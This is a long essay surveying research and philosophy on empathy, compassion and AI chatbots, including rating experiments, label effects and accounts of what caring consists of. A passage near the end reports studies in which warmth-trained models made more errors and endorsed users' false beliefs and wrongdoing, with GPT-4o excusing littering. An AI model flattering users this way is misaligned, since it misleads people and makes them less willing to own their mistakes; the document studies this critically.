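Ricard cites a study in which 60% of medical staff in the United States had suffered burnout at some time, but this figure doesn't show what caused it. Nurses also burn out because they work nights on understaffed wards, and would presumably burn out even if they didn't share their patients' pain. Singer says that burnout in health care and education comes partly from empathic distress, but the training studies can't establish this because none of them followed people at work to see who became exhausted.

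Surveys of health workers give Singer and Ricard's view some support. In 2013, Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and Jean Decety published a survey of 7,584 doctors. Doctors prone to personal distress tended to report more burnout and more symptoms of trauma from their patients' suffering. Those who felt more concern, and those who more often took other people's perspectives, tended to get more satisfaction from their work. But burnout may make doctors easily distressed, or an anxious temperament may cause both.

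Other studies seem to contradict the idea of empathy fatigue. In 2017, Helen Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed ten studies of health professionals. In eight, people with more empathy had less burnout. One found the opposite, and one had mixed results. In a 2009 study, Michael Krasner and colleagues gave 70 primary care doctors a long course in mindfulness and communication. The doctors' burnout fell and their empathy rose, but the study had no control group.

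These findings are less of a problem for Singer than they look, because of how the researchers measured empathy and burnout. Many studies of doctors, including Krasner's, use the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, which mainly measures understanding patients and conveying that understanding. A doctor can score well on it without sharing anyone's pain. Cynicism towards patients is also part of the usual definition of burnout, and a doctor who has become cynical about patients is unlikely to describe himself as empathic. Some of the link between high empathy and low burnout is therefore almost a matter of definition.

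It is also unclear whether burnout affects empathy or empathy affects burnout. In 2012, Franck Zenasni and colleagues set out three possibilities: burnout may destroy empathy, empathy may exhaust doctors and lead to burnout, or empathy may protect doctors by making their work more rewarding. All three could be true of different doctors, or of the same doctor at different times. Researchers can't distinguish between them with a survey that questions each doctor only once.

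The evidence that personal distress is a risk is stronger than the evidence that shared feeling wears people out. There is also little support for the common advice that staff should keep their distance. Ricard describes a nurse whose colleagues had learned to distance themselves. She told him that she felt she gained something from looking after people in pain, and was slightly ashamed to admit it.

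### Warmth in place of pain

The compassion in these studies is a feeling. Klimecki and colleagues define it as an emotion, and they judged the training a success partly because it made people feel good. One woman said she had felt "an enormous heat". Trautwein and colleagues told participants that compassion meant feelings of care, warmth and benevolence. So when compassion training works, it shows that one feeling can be easier to live with than another. Bloom can fairly use that to support the mildest claim, that compassion doesn't require shared feeling. But it isn't evidence for compassion without any feeling, and it fits theories that make feeling part of compassion at least as well as it fits his. A chatbot's freedom from fatigue has a different cause, since the chatbot has no distress for warmth to replace.

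Haakon Engen and Singer came a little closer to testing a less emotional approach in 2015. Klimecki and Singer describe how experienced meditators watched the distressing films and either practised compassion or used reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation differently to make it less upsetting. Reappraisal reduced negative feelings the most, and compassion increased positive feelings the most. If a helper only needs to avoid being overwhelmed, clear thinking may therefore work at least as well as warmth. But the meditators were only watching films, and someone who uses reappraisal to feel less upset about a friend may also become less likely to visit her.

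None of the experiments included anyone like Kant's philanthropist, who keeps helping because he thinks he should. Many people seem to visit a sick relative every week for years largely out of habit, feeling tender on some visits and bored on others. To find out whether warmth matters in the long run, researchers could train one group of volunteers in compassion, help another group promise to visit on a schedule, and count how many in each group were still visiting after a year.

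## Conveying care: whether the person helped needs the helper to feel

A volunteer who visits a hospital patient every week out of duty would do as well on a count of visits as one who comes out of affection, but the patient might see them differently. In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, Stocker (1976) used the example of a disappointed hospital patient to argue that modern ethics leaves out something people need from their friends. His example bears on conveying care, the last step from suffering to help.

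### Smith's hospital visits

In Stocker's example, a patient who is bored and restless after a long illness thanks his friend Smith for visiting again. When Smith says he is only doing his duty, the patient takes it for modesty. But as they talk, it becomes clear that Smith means it. He has come because he thinks he ought to, or because he knows nobody who needs cheering up more or would be easier to cheer up, and not because they are friends.

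Kant's philanthropist could have given the first reason. The second is more awkward for Bloom, because a rationally compassionate man with a free afternoon should look for the person who would gain most from a visit.

The patient seems to miss Smith's interest in him in particular, rather than Smith's feeling. Suppose Smith feels tender towards anyone in a hospital bed and would have sat just as happily with a stranger. The patient can still complain that the visit has little to do with him. Now suppose Smith comes because he has missed this patient's company, but is so worn out by his week that he feels little on the ward. Few patients would mind, and some would be touched that he came anyway. Sharing the patient's feelings would help least, since the patient is bored and a bored visitor is poor company.

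So the patient mainly seems to miss Smith's caring about him in particular, but Smith's feelings still matter. If Smith had never worried during the illness, and expected to feel nothing if the patient died, it would be hard to believe that he cared. People treat a friend's feelings as evidence that he cares, and many would say that the feelings are part of the caring. The case therefore fits the mildest claim about compassion, that it doesn't require shared feeling, but it doesn't support the bolder ones.

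Defenders of impartial ethics can answer Stocker with the philosopher Peter Railton's 1984 argument that a person can act from affection and keep the impartial standard in the background, as a check on how he spends his life overall. Smith could then visit because he likes the patient, and stop only if he realised that someone else needed him far more. Bloom could accept this, since he already allows some shared feeling at home. The argument is less useful for a helper with no special affection for anyone, such as a chatbot that answers whoever writes to it.

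### Being understood from within

The philosopher Olivia Bailey thinks people also want others to see that their emotions make sense. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding* (2022), she argues that this need is deep and that only empathy can meet it. By empathy she means imagining another person's perspective in an emotionally charged way.

A nurse who has seen hundreds of patients may predict exactly how frightened a woman will be the evening before her operation. The nurse knows the fear is normal but may not see it as reasonable. Someone who imagines the next morning from the woman's position, and feels a little of her fear, can see the anaesthetic as frightening. Bailey thinks it is good for the woman to be understood like this even if it leads to no further help. Trying to understand her is already a way of caring for her, because it responds to something she needs.

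If Bailey is right, shared feeling can be part of what a person wants from a helper, as well as a possible means to something else. Bloom's objections about bias and exhaustion don't answer this point. But a man who isn't afraid of anaesthetics can hear that the woman's uncle died under one and think, "Of course she's frightened." He seems to have recognised that her fear makes sense without feeling any of it. Bailey can reply that the man has only concluded that her fear makes sense and doesn't see it as she does. That difference is real, but it is unclear how often a frightened person would notice it or mind.

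A chatbot can also write "Of course you're frightened". Psychologists have run many experiments on how people respond to such sentences, and these help separate the effect of the words from the effect of who readers believe wrote them.

### Rating the words

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated each reply's compassion on a five-point scale and chose the better one.

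In the first two experiments, the human replies came from five people chosen from ten for writing the most compassionate answers. In the other two, they came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate in all four experiments. In the second and third, the researchers told some participants who had written each reply, which narrowed the gap.

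| Human replies written by | GPT-4's lead with authors hidden | GPT-4's lead with authors shown |
|---|---|---|
| People chosen for compassionate writing | 0.65 points | 0.27 points |
| Crisis line volunteers | 0.83 points | 0.38 points |

GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. In the last experiment, where all participants could see who wrote each reply, they also rated GPT-4's replies as more understanding, validating and caring than the volunteers'. The difference was largest for caring.

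The word "expert" in the title is too strong. The volunteers had trained to help people in crisis over the telephone, where they can hear a caller's voice and ask questions, but here they wrote single messages to imaginary strangers. In a further comparison, their replies were rated no more compassionate than those of the people chosen for their writing. Also, the judges weren't in distress themselves.

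### Changing only the label

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described something emotional in their own lives and received a reply that an AI had written. The researchers told some participants that a person had written it. These participants found the reply more empathic and supportive than the others did, and it left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

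*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025), a small student project at Stanford, reproduced the original effect with a different AI model and 272 usable participants. The human label raised ratings of empathy by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original.

Labeling a reply as human or AI matters more for some kinds of reply than for others. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, with which one of the researchers is affiliated, describes how Rubin's team had the AI write replies that stressed understanding the person, sharing the person's feelings, or caring and wanting to help. People rated the understanding replies almost the same under either label, but they rated the sharing and caring replies as more empathic when they thought a person had written them.

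This is roughly what we would expect if people think a machine can understand them but can't feel for them. It also counts a little against Bailey, or at least against the idea that people always want understanding to come from within. Participants accepted a machine's apparent understanding nearly as readily as a person's, though they may have had a shallower kind of understanding in mind than Bailey does.

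### How the same reply can be better and worth less

These findings are compatible because the two studies compared different things. Ovsyannikova's team compared AI text with human text and found that the AI's was rated higher. Rubin's team varied only the label on the same kind of text, and people preferred what was labeled human. When people see an AI's text with its true label, both effects operate at once, and the result depends on which is larger. GPT-4's text scored 0.83 points higher than the crisis line volunteers' when raters didn't know who had written each response. Telling them reduced that lead by 0.45 points, to 0.38.

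When people receive replies about their own troubles, the benefit of an AI reply and the harm of its AI label may cancel out. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Yidan Yin and others in which AI replies made recipients feel more heard than human replies did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. With correct labels, human and AI replies did about equally well.

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reaches the same view of the two effects. The review carries some weight because its four writers include both Anat Perry, a critic of AI empathy, and Michael Inzlicht, who has defended it. They also call it a paradox that people still prefer empathy from other people even when they rate the AI's higher.

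Better models could write more impressive text, but that wouldn't necessarily reduce the penalty that comes with the AI label. Rubin's participants marked the AI down for words they would have liked from a person, and better wording wouldn't remove that objection.

### Choosing who replies

The paradox comes mainly from *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). In three of its four studies, participants repeatedly imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should reply to each, knowing that they would later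 receive real replies to two.

| Situations and human writers | How often people chose a human | How much higher they rated AI replies, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined; research assistants replied to online participants | 57% | 0.9 |
| Imagined; research assistants replied to students | 58% | 0.8 |
| Imagined; selected writers and crisis volunteers replied to students | 62% | 0.2 |
| Participants' own; online strangers replied | 58% | 0.3 |

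The preference for people was consistent but mild. In the first and last studies, about a quarter of participants mostly chose the AI. The AI's lead in the ratings was also much smaller when the human writers were better, so it partly reflects how well undergraduates write to strangers. Because participants rated only the replies they had chosen, the human and AI replies in the last study were about different events, and some participants might have saved the harder event for a person.

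Rubin's team found stronger evidence of what people want by letting participants choose between an immediate AI reply and waiting for a human one. Many waited. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, they expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Some waited only for a person to read their account, with no reply at all. They can't have been waiting for a better-worded reply, so perhaps they wanted someone to know what had happened to them, which is closer to Bailey's idea than anything in the ratings.

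### Relief at not being judged

A listener who can care about someone can also think badly of them. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, suggest that AI has an advantage in comforting people after small humiliations because people don't think it has feelings, and so don't expect it to judge them.

In one experiment, 600 people imagined that a traffic jam had made them late for work at a university bookshop, and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about it to a supposed coworker or a supposed AI system, then all heard the same recorded message of support. Those who believed it came from the AI were less afraid that the recipient thought badly of them. They were also less anxious, scoring 3.19 on a five-point scale compared with 3.73 for those who believed it came from the coworker. In a second experiment with 1,099 people, a stranger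 from a support hotline did no better than the coworker.

The benefit was harder to find in real conversations. In the third experiment, 448 people described a bad encounter of their own and received one message from either GPT-3.5 Turbo or another participant. Those who heard from the AI feared judgement less, but on average they were no less anxious, stressed or upset afterwards than those who heard from a person. Raveendhran and Foulk argue that the lower fear still improved people's well-being indirectly, which is possible despite the lack of an average benefit.

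In the fourth and fifth experiments, everyone talked to the same GPT-4o chatbot, but some believed it was a trained hotline worker. Those who knew it was an AI were more likely to say it was more empathic than they had expected. This can be reconciled with Rubin's results because participants expected so little empathy from AI that a chatbot could easily exceed their expectations and still seem less empathic than a person. Before the conversation in one of the experiments, they rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.77 out of 7 and people's at 6.18.

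In one of the experiments, participants also said they could count on the AI more to help them after bad encounters, perhaps because they were thinking of hotline waiting times.

### What short messages leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from brief written exchanges between strangers. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Thornton (2026) criticises the claim that AI is better at empathy than people, partly because that claim rests on experiments in which models answered short emotional passages and third parties judged the answers.

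Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, also has a less flattering explanation for the models' success, which he compares to the wisdom of crowds in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. When hundreds of people at a livestock fair in 1906 guessed an animal's weight, many were far off, but their errors largely cancelled and the average was very close. A language model has learned from countless people consoling one another, and it produces something like their average, without the clumsy remarks any one of them might make. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," Thornton says.

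This explains why a model's first message can beat a person's. The message may still be useful, since an average of good advice may be good advice. But friends can also help in ways that an average of messages can't. They remember that the person they're helping hates lilies, notice that she has stopped eating, and come back next week. In Stocker's example, the patient would have rated any single visit from Smith highly before learning that Smith came out of duty.

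The human helpers in these experiments also write empathetic replies because a researcher has asked them to, and they may feel very little for the imaginary recipient. The experiments then partly compare two performances of empathy, one by a system with far more practice at writing. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how AI would compare with someone the recipient already has a relationship with, or how people would feel about an AI they had known for a long time.

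### Empathy as a promise

Perry thinks the value people place on human empathy has a function. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she proposes that empathy from a person changes what the recipient expects from that person later, because it suggests closeness and future commitment. This works less well when the empathy takes little effort, is automated, or is delegated to something else.

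Suppose a patient has 100 acquaintances, and half of them would still visit in the ninth week of her recovery. Of the 50 who would, 40 write her a long, thoughtful letter before the operation. Of the 50 who wouldn't, only 10 do. So 40 of the 50 letters she gets are from people who would still visit, and a letter raises the chance that its writer is one of them from 50% to 80%. It is good evidence because it takes an evening to write, and few people who don't much care will do that.

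Now suppose a chatbot can write the letter in seconds, and 45 of the loyal acquaintances and 40 of the others send one. Only about 53% of the letters (45 of 85) now come from loyal people, so getting one barely helps her work out whom to rely on. The letters may still be more beautiful than before, and strangers might rate them higher.

The account fits two of the findings well. First, Rubin's participants thought less of a supposedly human reply if they suspected that an AI had helped with it, though Zhao's smaller study didn't find this reliably. Second, the label mattered most for replies about sharing and caring, which suggest commitment more than replies about understanding do.

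This account fits other findings less well. If people value empathy because it takes effort, they should see less effort in AI replies. But in all four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants rated the AI's replies as more effortful, and the more effort they saw in a reply, the more empathetic they found it. They may have been judging how much work the text would have taken a person. Perry can also say that effort matters only as a sign of commitment, and that a chatbot's long message doesn't show any. But a stranger in an online experiment makes no commitment either, since the participants will never hear from that person again. Perhaps people value effort out of a habit formed in friendships, even in situations where the habit has no use.

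Perry's account also doesn't fully explain why the patient is disappointed that Smith visits out of duty. A man with a strong sense of duty may be the most reliable visitor of all, and will probably still be coming in the ninth week, so the patient should be delighted if reliability is all that matters. The account does better with Smith's other reason for visiting, which is that nobody is easier to cheer up. A friend who visits for that reason will go elsewhere as soon as he meets somebody easier to cheer up.

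### The case for AI expressions of empathy

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) considers how empathy affects the person receiving it. Empathy from a machine would have little point if its value lay only in what it shows about the giver. The paper's four writers, who include Bloom and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, had disagreed about empathy before. They leave open whether AI can really be empathic and speak only of "expressions of empathy". They claim that such expressions can make people feel understood and cared for, and that human welfare could improve if more people felt this way.

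They give several reasons for thinking AI could do this. People tell chatbots things they would be embarrassed to tell a person. Chatbots don't get tired, and they don't reserve their kindness for friends. In their own trials, ChatGPT expressed empathy equally for different groups and refused to unfairly favour a person it had sympathised with. Those trials were informal, and the larger experiments since then on donations and group identity have found that models can be partial too. The point about tiredness is safer, and it matters because many people have nobody else to talk to at three in the morning.

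Inzlicht and colleagues also list a good many risks:

- People who get used to endless patience may find their friends' limited supply disappointing.
- They may leave comforting others to machines and become worse at it.
- A company could use a chatbot's apparent affection to manipulate its users.
- A chatbot that sympathises with everything may encourage someone who is treating other people badly.

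These risks grow with the very qualities that make the chatbot attractive, so a developer can't easily keep the benefits and remove the dangers.

### Whether the comfort is a deception

Inzlicht and colleagues say that using empathic AI without telling people is dishonest and manipulative, and few people disagree. The harder case is someone who knows she is talking to a machine and feels cared for anyway.

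The philosopher Alexander Pruss thinks it is wrong for chatbots to make people feel cared for when nobody cares. In *AI and emotion*, Pruss (2026) imagines a pill that gives people the warm feeling of having done something selfless when they haven't. He thinks taking the pill would be wrong even for someone who knows what it does, because the feeling is too morally important to fake. He thinks the feeling that somebody cares about one's troubles is important in the same way, and is appropriate only if somebody does. Pruss argues that developers deliberately tune chatbots to produce this feeling, which is partly why he turned down paid work reviewing one company's models.

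He allows that people may use a chatbot for other purposes and accept some misplaced gratitude as a side effect. He also thinks plays and films are different, since an audience's feelings towards imaginary people are in a sense hypothetical. A critic could say that a lonely person's feelings towards a chatbot may be hypothetical too. Inzlicht and colleagues make a similar comparison between chatbot friends and television characters. But few people ask a television character for marriage advice, and some users of the companion app Replika regard it as a boyfriend or girlfriend.

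Pruss's argument seems stronger against the feeling that somebody cares than against comfort in general. A recording of rain, or a clear explanation of what the anaesthetist will do, can calm a frightened woman without making her think that anyone cares about her. A chatbot could give her much of this comfort without claiming to feel anything. It could write "That sounds frightening", which may be true whoever writes it, and leave out "My heart aches for you", which is false if the writer has no feelings. Rubin's results suggest that little comfort would be lost by leaving out the second kind of sentence, because people discount it anyway when they know an AI wrote it.

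Thornton compares empathic AI with placebos. A doctor who gives out sugar pills as medicine deceives patients even if they feel better, and feeling better may also stop them from looking for a treatment that works. A chatbot poses the second risk even when users are told what it is.

### Soothing and helping

The friend who is afraid of the anaesthetic may feel much calmer after a kind message, and that is all she needs if her fear is only nerves. But if she is afraid because her uncle died under anaesthetic, she may have inherited a dangerous reaction to it. Soothing her would then leave her in danger unless somebody also told the anaesthetist before the morning.

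In *Computer says "No"*, Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) base their case against empathetic chatbots on this difference. They argue that painful emotions show people what they value and move them to act. If a manager passes over the best candidate because of her sex, a colleague's anger may lead him to complain. A chatbot that calms him takes away that motive without correcting the injustice. They call such a system an "emotional pacifier".

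Pleasant emotions can also be mistaken. A man who is proud of his nephew's marks in mathematics would be wrong to feel prouder because the nephew cheated. Someone can also fear a real danger for a bad reason, as when he fears tsunamis because he thinks they cause genetic mutations. Anger at a man with a gun may be entirely justified but unwise to show. To respond well, a helper has to judge whether the emotion fits the facts, whether the person has good reasons for it, and whether it will do them any good.

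A friend also has to know the person he is helping. He may encourage the anger of a woman who never stands up for herself, and try to calm one who picks fights. Curry and Cercas Curry think conversational AI can't make such judgements because it doesn't understand emotions, and that nobody can hold it responsible when it gets them wrong. They conclude that chatbots shouldn't try to regulate people's emotions or imitate empathy, though they allow that validating feelings may be useful in psychotherapy or education.

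They wrote before ChatGPT was widely used, and their claim that AI can't identify emotions now looks wrong. Their worry about judgement holds up better, because a system can recognise that a man is angry with his wife and still be wrong to take his side.

In a 2025 paper, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher tested whether making models sound warmer makes them less reliable. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot replies in about 1,600 real conversations, making the tone warmer but keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: two versions of Llama, one model each from Mistral and Qwen, and GPT-4o. The models answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine before and after this training.

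The warmer models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, with increases ranging from about 5 points on trivia to nearly 9 on medicine. When the user also mentioned feeling sad, the gap grew to about 12 points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a false belief that the user had stated. A warm model may therefore fail to correct a frightened patient who thinks she can eat breakfast before her operation.

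The researchers checked two other explanations. Training the models in the same way to sound cold didn't cause a similar drop in accuracy, so the training process alone didn't explain the drop. The warm models also did about as well as before on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't become generally less capable. Perhaps people often soften the truth when they are being kind, and the models learned the two habits together.

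In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement, and how it affects the person talking to the model. They first compared 11 leading models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did, even when it involved deceiving someone or breaking the law. Some requests came from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the researchers chose posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in about half of these cases. One person had left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

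The team then ran three experiments with about 2,400 people. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic model or one that disagreed more readily. After a single conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologise or put things right. They also trusted that model more and were more inclined to use it again.

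When Cheng's team kept the content of the advice but made the tone more neutral, the chatbot's agreement did people much the same harm. So a developer who followed Curry and Cercas Curry and removed every sympathetic phrase could still have a chatbot that told people they were right. Cheng's results are compatible with the finding by Ibrahim's team that training for warmth can make a model agree too readily.

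Cheng's results also make the earlier ratings harder to interpret. People in those experiments mostly judged how compassionate, validating or comforting a reply was, and a reply that takes someone's side will often score well on all of these. A friend who said, "I think you owe her an apology," might have been rated lowest. The AI's lead may therefore come partly from good writing and partly from flattery. Neither Ovsyannikova's experiments nor Wenger's measured whether people acted more sensibly afterwards.

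Curry and Cercas Curry mention another option but don't pursue it. They suggest that if Bloom is right about empathy, developers might stop trying to make conversational AI imitate people and instead aim for agents of rational compassion. Such a chatbot would ask the frightened woman how her uncle died before trying to calm her. Some users would rate it lower, which is difficult for a company to accept when it trains its models on those ratings.

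## Whether a system that feels nothing can be compassionate

A chatbot that asks the frightened woman how her uncle died is doing what a compassionate person would do. Whether it is compassionate is another matter. Anyone persuaded by Bloom may be tempted by a short argument that it could be:

1. Compassion does not require shared feeling.
2. AI systems do not share anyone's feelings.
3. Therefore, their lack of shared feeling does not stop AI systems from being compassionate.

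The argument is valid, since lacking something that compassion doesn't require can't stop anyone from being compassionate. But the same argument applies to bricks, so bricks must fail to be compassionate for some reason other than not sharing anyone's feelings. The argument doesn't show whether AI systems have whatever bricks lack.

Bloom and Prinz recommend concern in place of empathy, but a system that feels nothing lacks felt concern as well as shared feeling. Extending the case against empathy to compassionate machines would also require showing that compassion doesn't need felt concern, which neither Bloom nor Prinz tries to do.

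Whether a system that feels nothing can be compassionate depends on what the caring in compassion consists of, which people have long disagreed about. *Explorations into the nature and function of compassion* mentions that Schopenhauer and Nietzsche argued about compassion partly because they defined it differently, with Nietzsche treating it as a form of pity. More recent writers have identified the caring with a feeling, a judgement, a desire, or a pattern of attention and action.

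### Compassion as a feeling

In *Compassion*, Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas (2010) define compassion as the feeling that arises when someone witnesses another's suffering and that makes them want to help. They argue that it is a separate emotion from shared distress, sadness and love. When people rate their own emotions, their ratings of "compassionate" and "sympathetic" tend to rise and fall together, while "sad" and "heavyhearted" form a separate group. They think compassion evolved because it kept helpless babies alive, made people more attractive as mates, and helped them cooperate with people outside the family.

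In *Compassion* (2010), an essay first published in 1980, the philosopher Lawrence Blum describes something longer-lasting. He says a compassionate person dwells in imagination on another's condition, actively wants that person's good, sees them as a fellow human being, and responds with some strength of emotion. Goetz and colleagues classify this as an attitude rather than a feeling, but Blum insists that it has "an irreducible affective dimension". A nurse can have this attitude while she is concentrating on a dose and feels nothing in particular, but not if she never feels anything for her patients.

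On either view, a system that feels nothing cannot be compassionate, though a different kind of machine might be. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) consider what a robot would need to feel sorry for someone. They start from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's idea that feelings express how well a body and mind are doing. A low battery threatens a robot's functioning much as hunger threatens a baby's, but a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger doesn't seem to feel bad about its battery. Lim and Yalçin would therefore add a central component, modelled on the brain's insula, that marks the robot's bodily states as good or bad and influences its behaviour. They would also have the robot learn its emotions as infants do, from people who comfort and scold it. Lim and a colleague described a simple version in 2015.

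Nobody knows whether a complete version would feel anything. (Researchers have also found patterns inside language models that represent emotions and influence what the models write, but such patterns could exist without any feeling.) Lim and Yalçin doubt that anyone should build such a robot, because if it can feel pain, people can hurt it. It would also want to remove the causes of its pain, which might include unhappy people who came to it for comfort. This second danger is a machine form of personal distress. A designer who agreed with Bloom would try to build in concern without distress, but nobody knows how to give a machine either one.

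### Compassion as a judgement

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum treats emotions as judgements about what matters. She applies this view to compassion in her 2002 lecture *Compassion & terror* and at greater length in her book *Upheavals of Thought* (2001). On her account, a compassionate person judges that someone's suffering is serious, that it isn't simply the sufferer's own fault, and that the sufferer's good is among her own goals. People don't have compassion for a man who has lost his toothbrush, because the loss isn't serious. A woman may know that a flood has killed thousands of strangers and have no compassion for them, because they play no part in her goals. Nussbaum accepts that compassion often comes with bodily feelings, such as a lump in the throat, but she leaves them out of the definition because they vary so much between people and occasions.

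Nussbaum also asks whether feeling compassion for someone requires thinking that you could suffer the same misfortune. Rousseau said that kings have no pity for their subjects because they expect never to be ordinary men. Nussbaum thinks a sense of shared vulnerability helps people to be compassionate but isn't strictly necessary, since an all-knowing god could grasp how bad human pain is without being at any risk of it. On this view, a chatbot's inability to fall ill or be injured doesn't by itself rule out compassion.

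A system that feels nothing could plausibly make the first two judgements, unless Prinz is right that moral judgements consist of emotions. The judgement about goals is harder. A company can instruct a chatbot to put the user's welfare first, then remove the instruction the next day. Training can produce more stable goals, but Nussbaum means the goals that make up a person's own flourishing. A mother, for example, is herself worse off when her child is ill. If nothing can go well or badly for a system, a patient's recovery can't be part of its flourishing.

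A system that feels nothing may still be compassionate if it has goals that govern what it does. One of a hospice's goals is its patients' comfort, and people call some hospices compassionate even though a hospice feels nothing, but they probably mean that the staff are compassionate.

Critics of Nussbaum also object that someone could sincerely make all these judgements and feel nothing. She can answer that such a person hasn't fully taken them in. That may be right about people, but being upset is one of the main signs that they have taken such a judgement in. A machine without feelings would have to show it in some other way, such as by what it was prepared to give up.

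### Compassion as a desire

In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that being a good person means wanting the right things for their own sake. They write mainly about good will, but the idea applies easily to compassion. A compassionate man wants his friend to stop suffering, and not as a means to anything else. When she recovers, he is pleased because he has got what he wanted, but this pleasure is an effect of the desire and not part of it.

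This sounds promising for machines, especially given Arpaly and Schroeder's account of desire. They think that someone wants a thing for its own sake if his brain treats it as a reward. If he wants his friend to be well, news that the friend is better sets off a learning signal, which strengthens the habits of thought and action that led up to it. Reinforcement learning in AI works on a similar principle.

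But the training signal for a language model usually comes from a program that scores the model's answers, and an answer can score well without anybody suffering less. As Fabes and colleagues emphasise, conversations don't normally change a model's weights after its release. If a woman tells a chatbot that she has recovered, this doesn't register as a reward anywhere in the model. So on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, a typical chatbot doesn't want her to recover.

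A system could meet their conditions without feeling anything if it kept learning and its learning signal rose whenever it concluded that somebody was suffering less. Its designers would have to make sure it checked its conclusions, or it might learn to believe that everyone was fine.

Philosophers who define desire more loosely, as a disposition, might say that some trained models already have desires. Fabes and colleagues object that an AI companion has no interest in the user that persists between messages. The model runs only when it receives input, and if it seems to send a "good morning" unprompted, a separate timer has triggered it.

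That doesn't settle the matter. People still have desires while they sleep, and a forgetful man may need his phone to remind him to visit a friend. But he set the reminder because he wanted to go, whereas a company may have set the companion's timer to keep the user subscribing.

### Compassion as a pattern of attention and action

The psychologist Paul Gilbert, who developed a psychotherapy based on compassion, defines it as sensitivity to suffering together with a commitment to relieve and prevent it. *Dimension‐Specific Attentional Sensitivity in Fears of Compassion* divides this into noticing and engaging with signs of suffering, and having the motivation and skill to act on them. Gilbert thinks of compassion as a motive behind what people do, which he traces in *Compassion* (2020) to the care that animals give their young. Someone could go further and say that caring simply is the reliable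 pattern of noticing suffering and helping. CaML's definition of a compassionate model comes close to this.

A system that feels nothing could in principle meet this standard, but the standard may be too easy to meet. A smoke alarm connected to a sprinkler also detects danger and prevents suffering very reliably. A defender of the standard can exclude the sprinkler by requiring the helper to be flexible, which means noticing kinds of suffering that nobody prepared it for, weighing them against other things, and trying something else when the help isn't working.

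A nurse who does all this from duty alone is harder to exclude. *Notes on Compassion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes compassion from care that people give professionally or dutifully without being compassionate. Many people would agree, but others would call the nurse compassionate and wonder what more her patients could ask for. Stocker's patient did want more than dutiful care, but he wanted friendship, which is more than compassion.

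### What the sceptics deny

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that AI can never give patients the empathy they need from a doctor. In one of their examples, a patient says anxiously that her headache just kept coming back, and tells the rest of the story only if the doctor seems to notice her worry. They cite research suggesting that patients tell such doctors more and trust them more, and that this trust makes patients more likely to follow their treatment. They think the doctor notices her worry by resonating with her emotions, which guides his attention to what matters to her, whereas an AI system could only apply general rules to her case.

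They argue that AI lacks an intention to help, and that without one it can attend to the right thing only by accident. This argument doesn't depend on whether machines have conscious feelings, and they would make the same objection to a conscious machine built from computer chips. They say that empathizing doesn't require any particular felt state, and that attending to one's own feelings can get in the way. Like The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, they compare a system that reads emotions without feeling them to a psychopath, though a psychopath has his own aims, which a chatbot may lack.

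Montemayor and colleagues allow that compassion and sympathy "might be reproducible" in AI, so strictly speaking they deny only that AI can have empathy. The concession is odd because an intention to help is more central to compassion than to empathy. AI systems can't be compassionate without such an intention, and if they can have one, the main objection to empathic AI fails.

"Accident" also seems the wrong word for the results of training. If developers train a model to notice distress and it then does so in thousands of new conversations, that is no more accidental than a mother's attention to her baby's cry, which evolution produced. A better objection would be that the trained disposition is shallow, as it was in the models that spared animals only when their instructions mentioned morality.

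Tagesson and Stenseke quote two reasons that Perry (2023) gives in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. The first is that people who know an AI wrote a message can't feel that anyone shares their pain or joy. The second is that empathy requiring no time or emotion can't show people that they are important to anybody. Both are reasons people might value AI empathy less, but they don't show that the system doesn't care. If compassion doesn't require shared feeling, the first reason doesn't count against calling an AI compassionate.

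Tagesson and Stenseke reply that a parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child believes in it. They also describe an experiment in which people found an AI more empathetic after researchers led them to believe it had caring motives. That result supports the sceptic's case at least as well, because it suggests people's impressions of caring can change without any change in the system.

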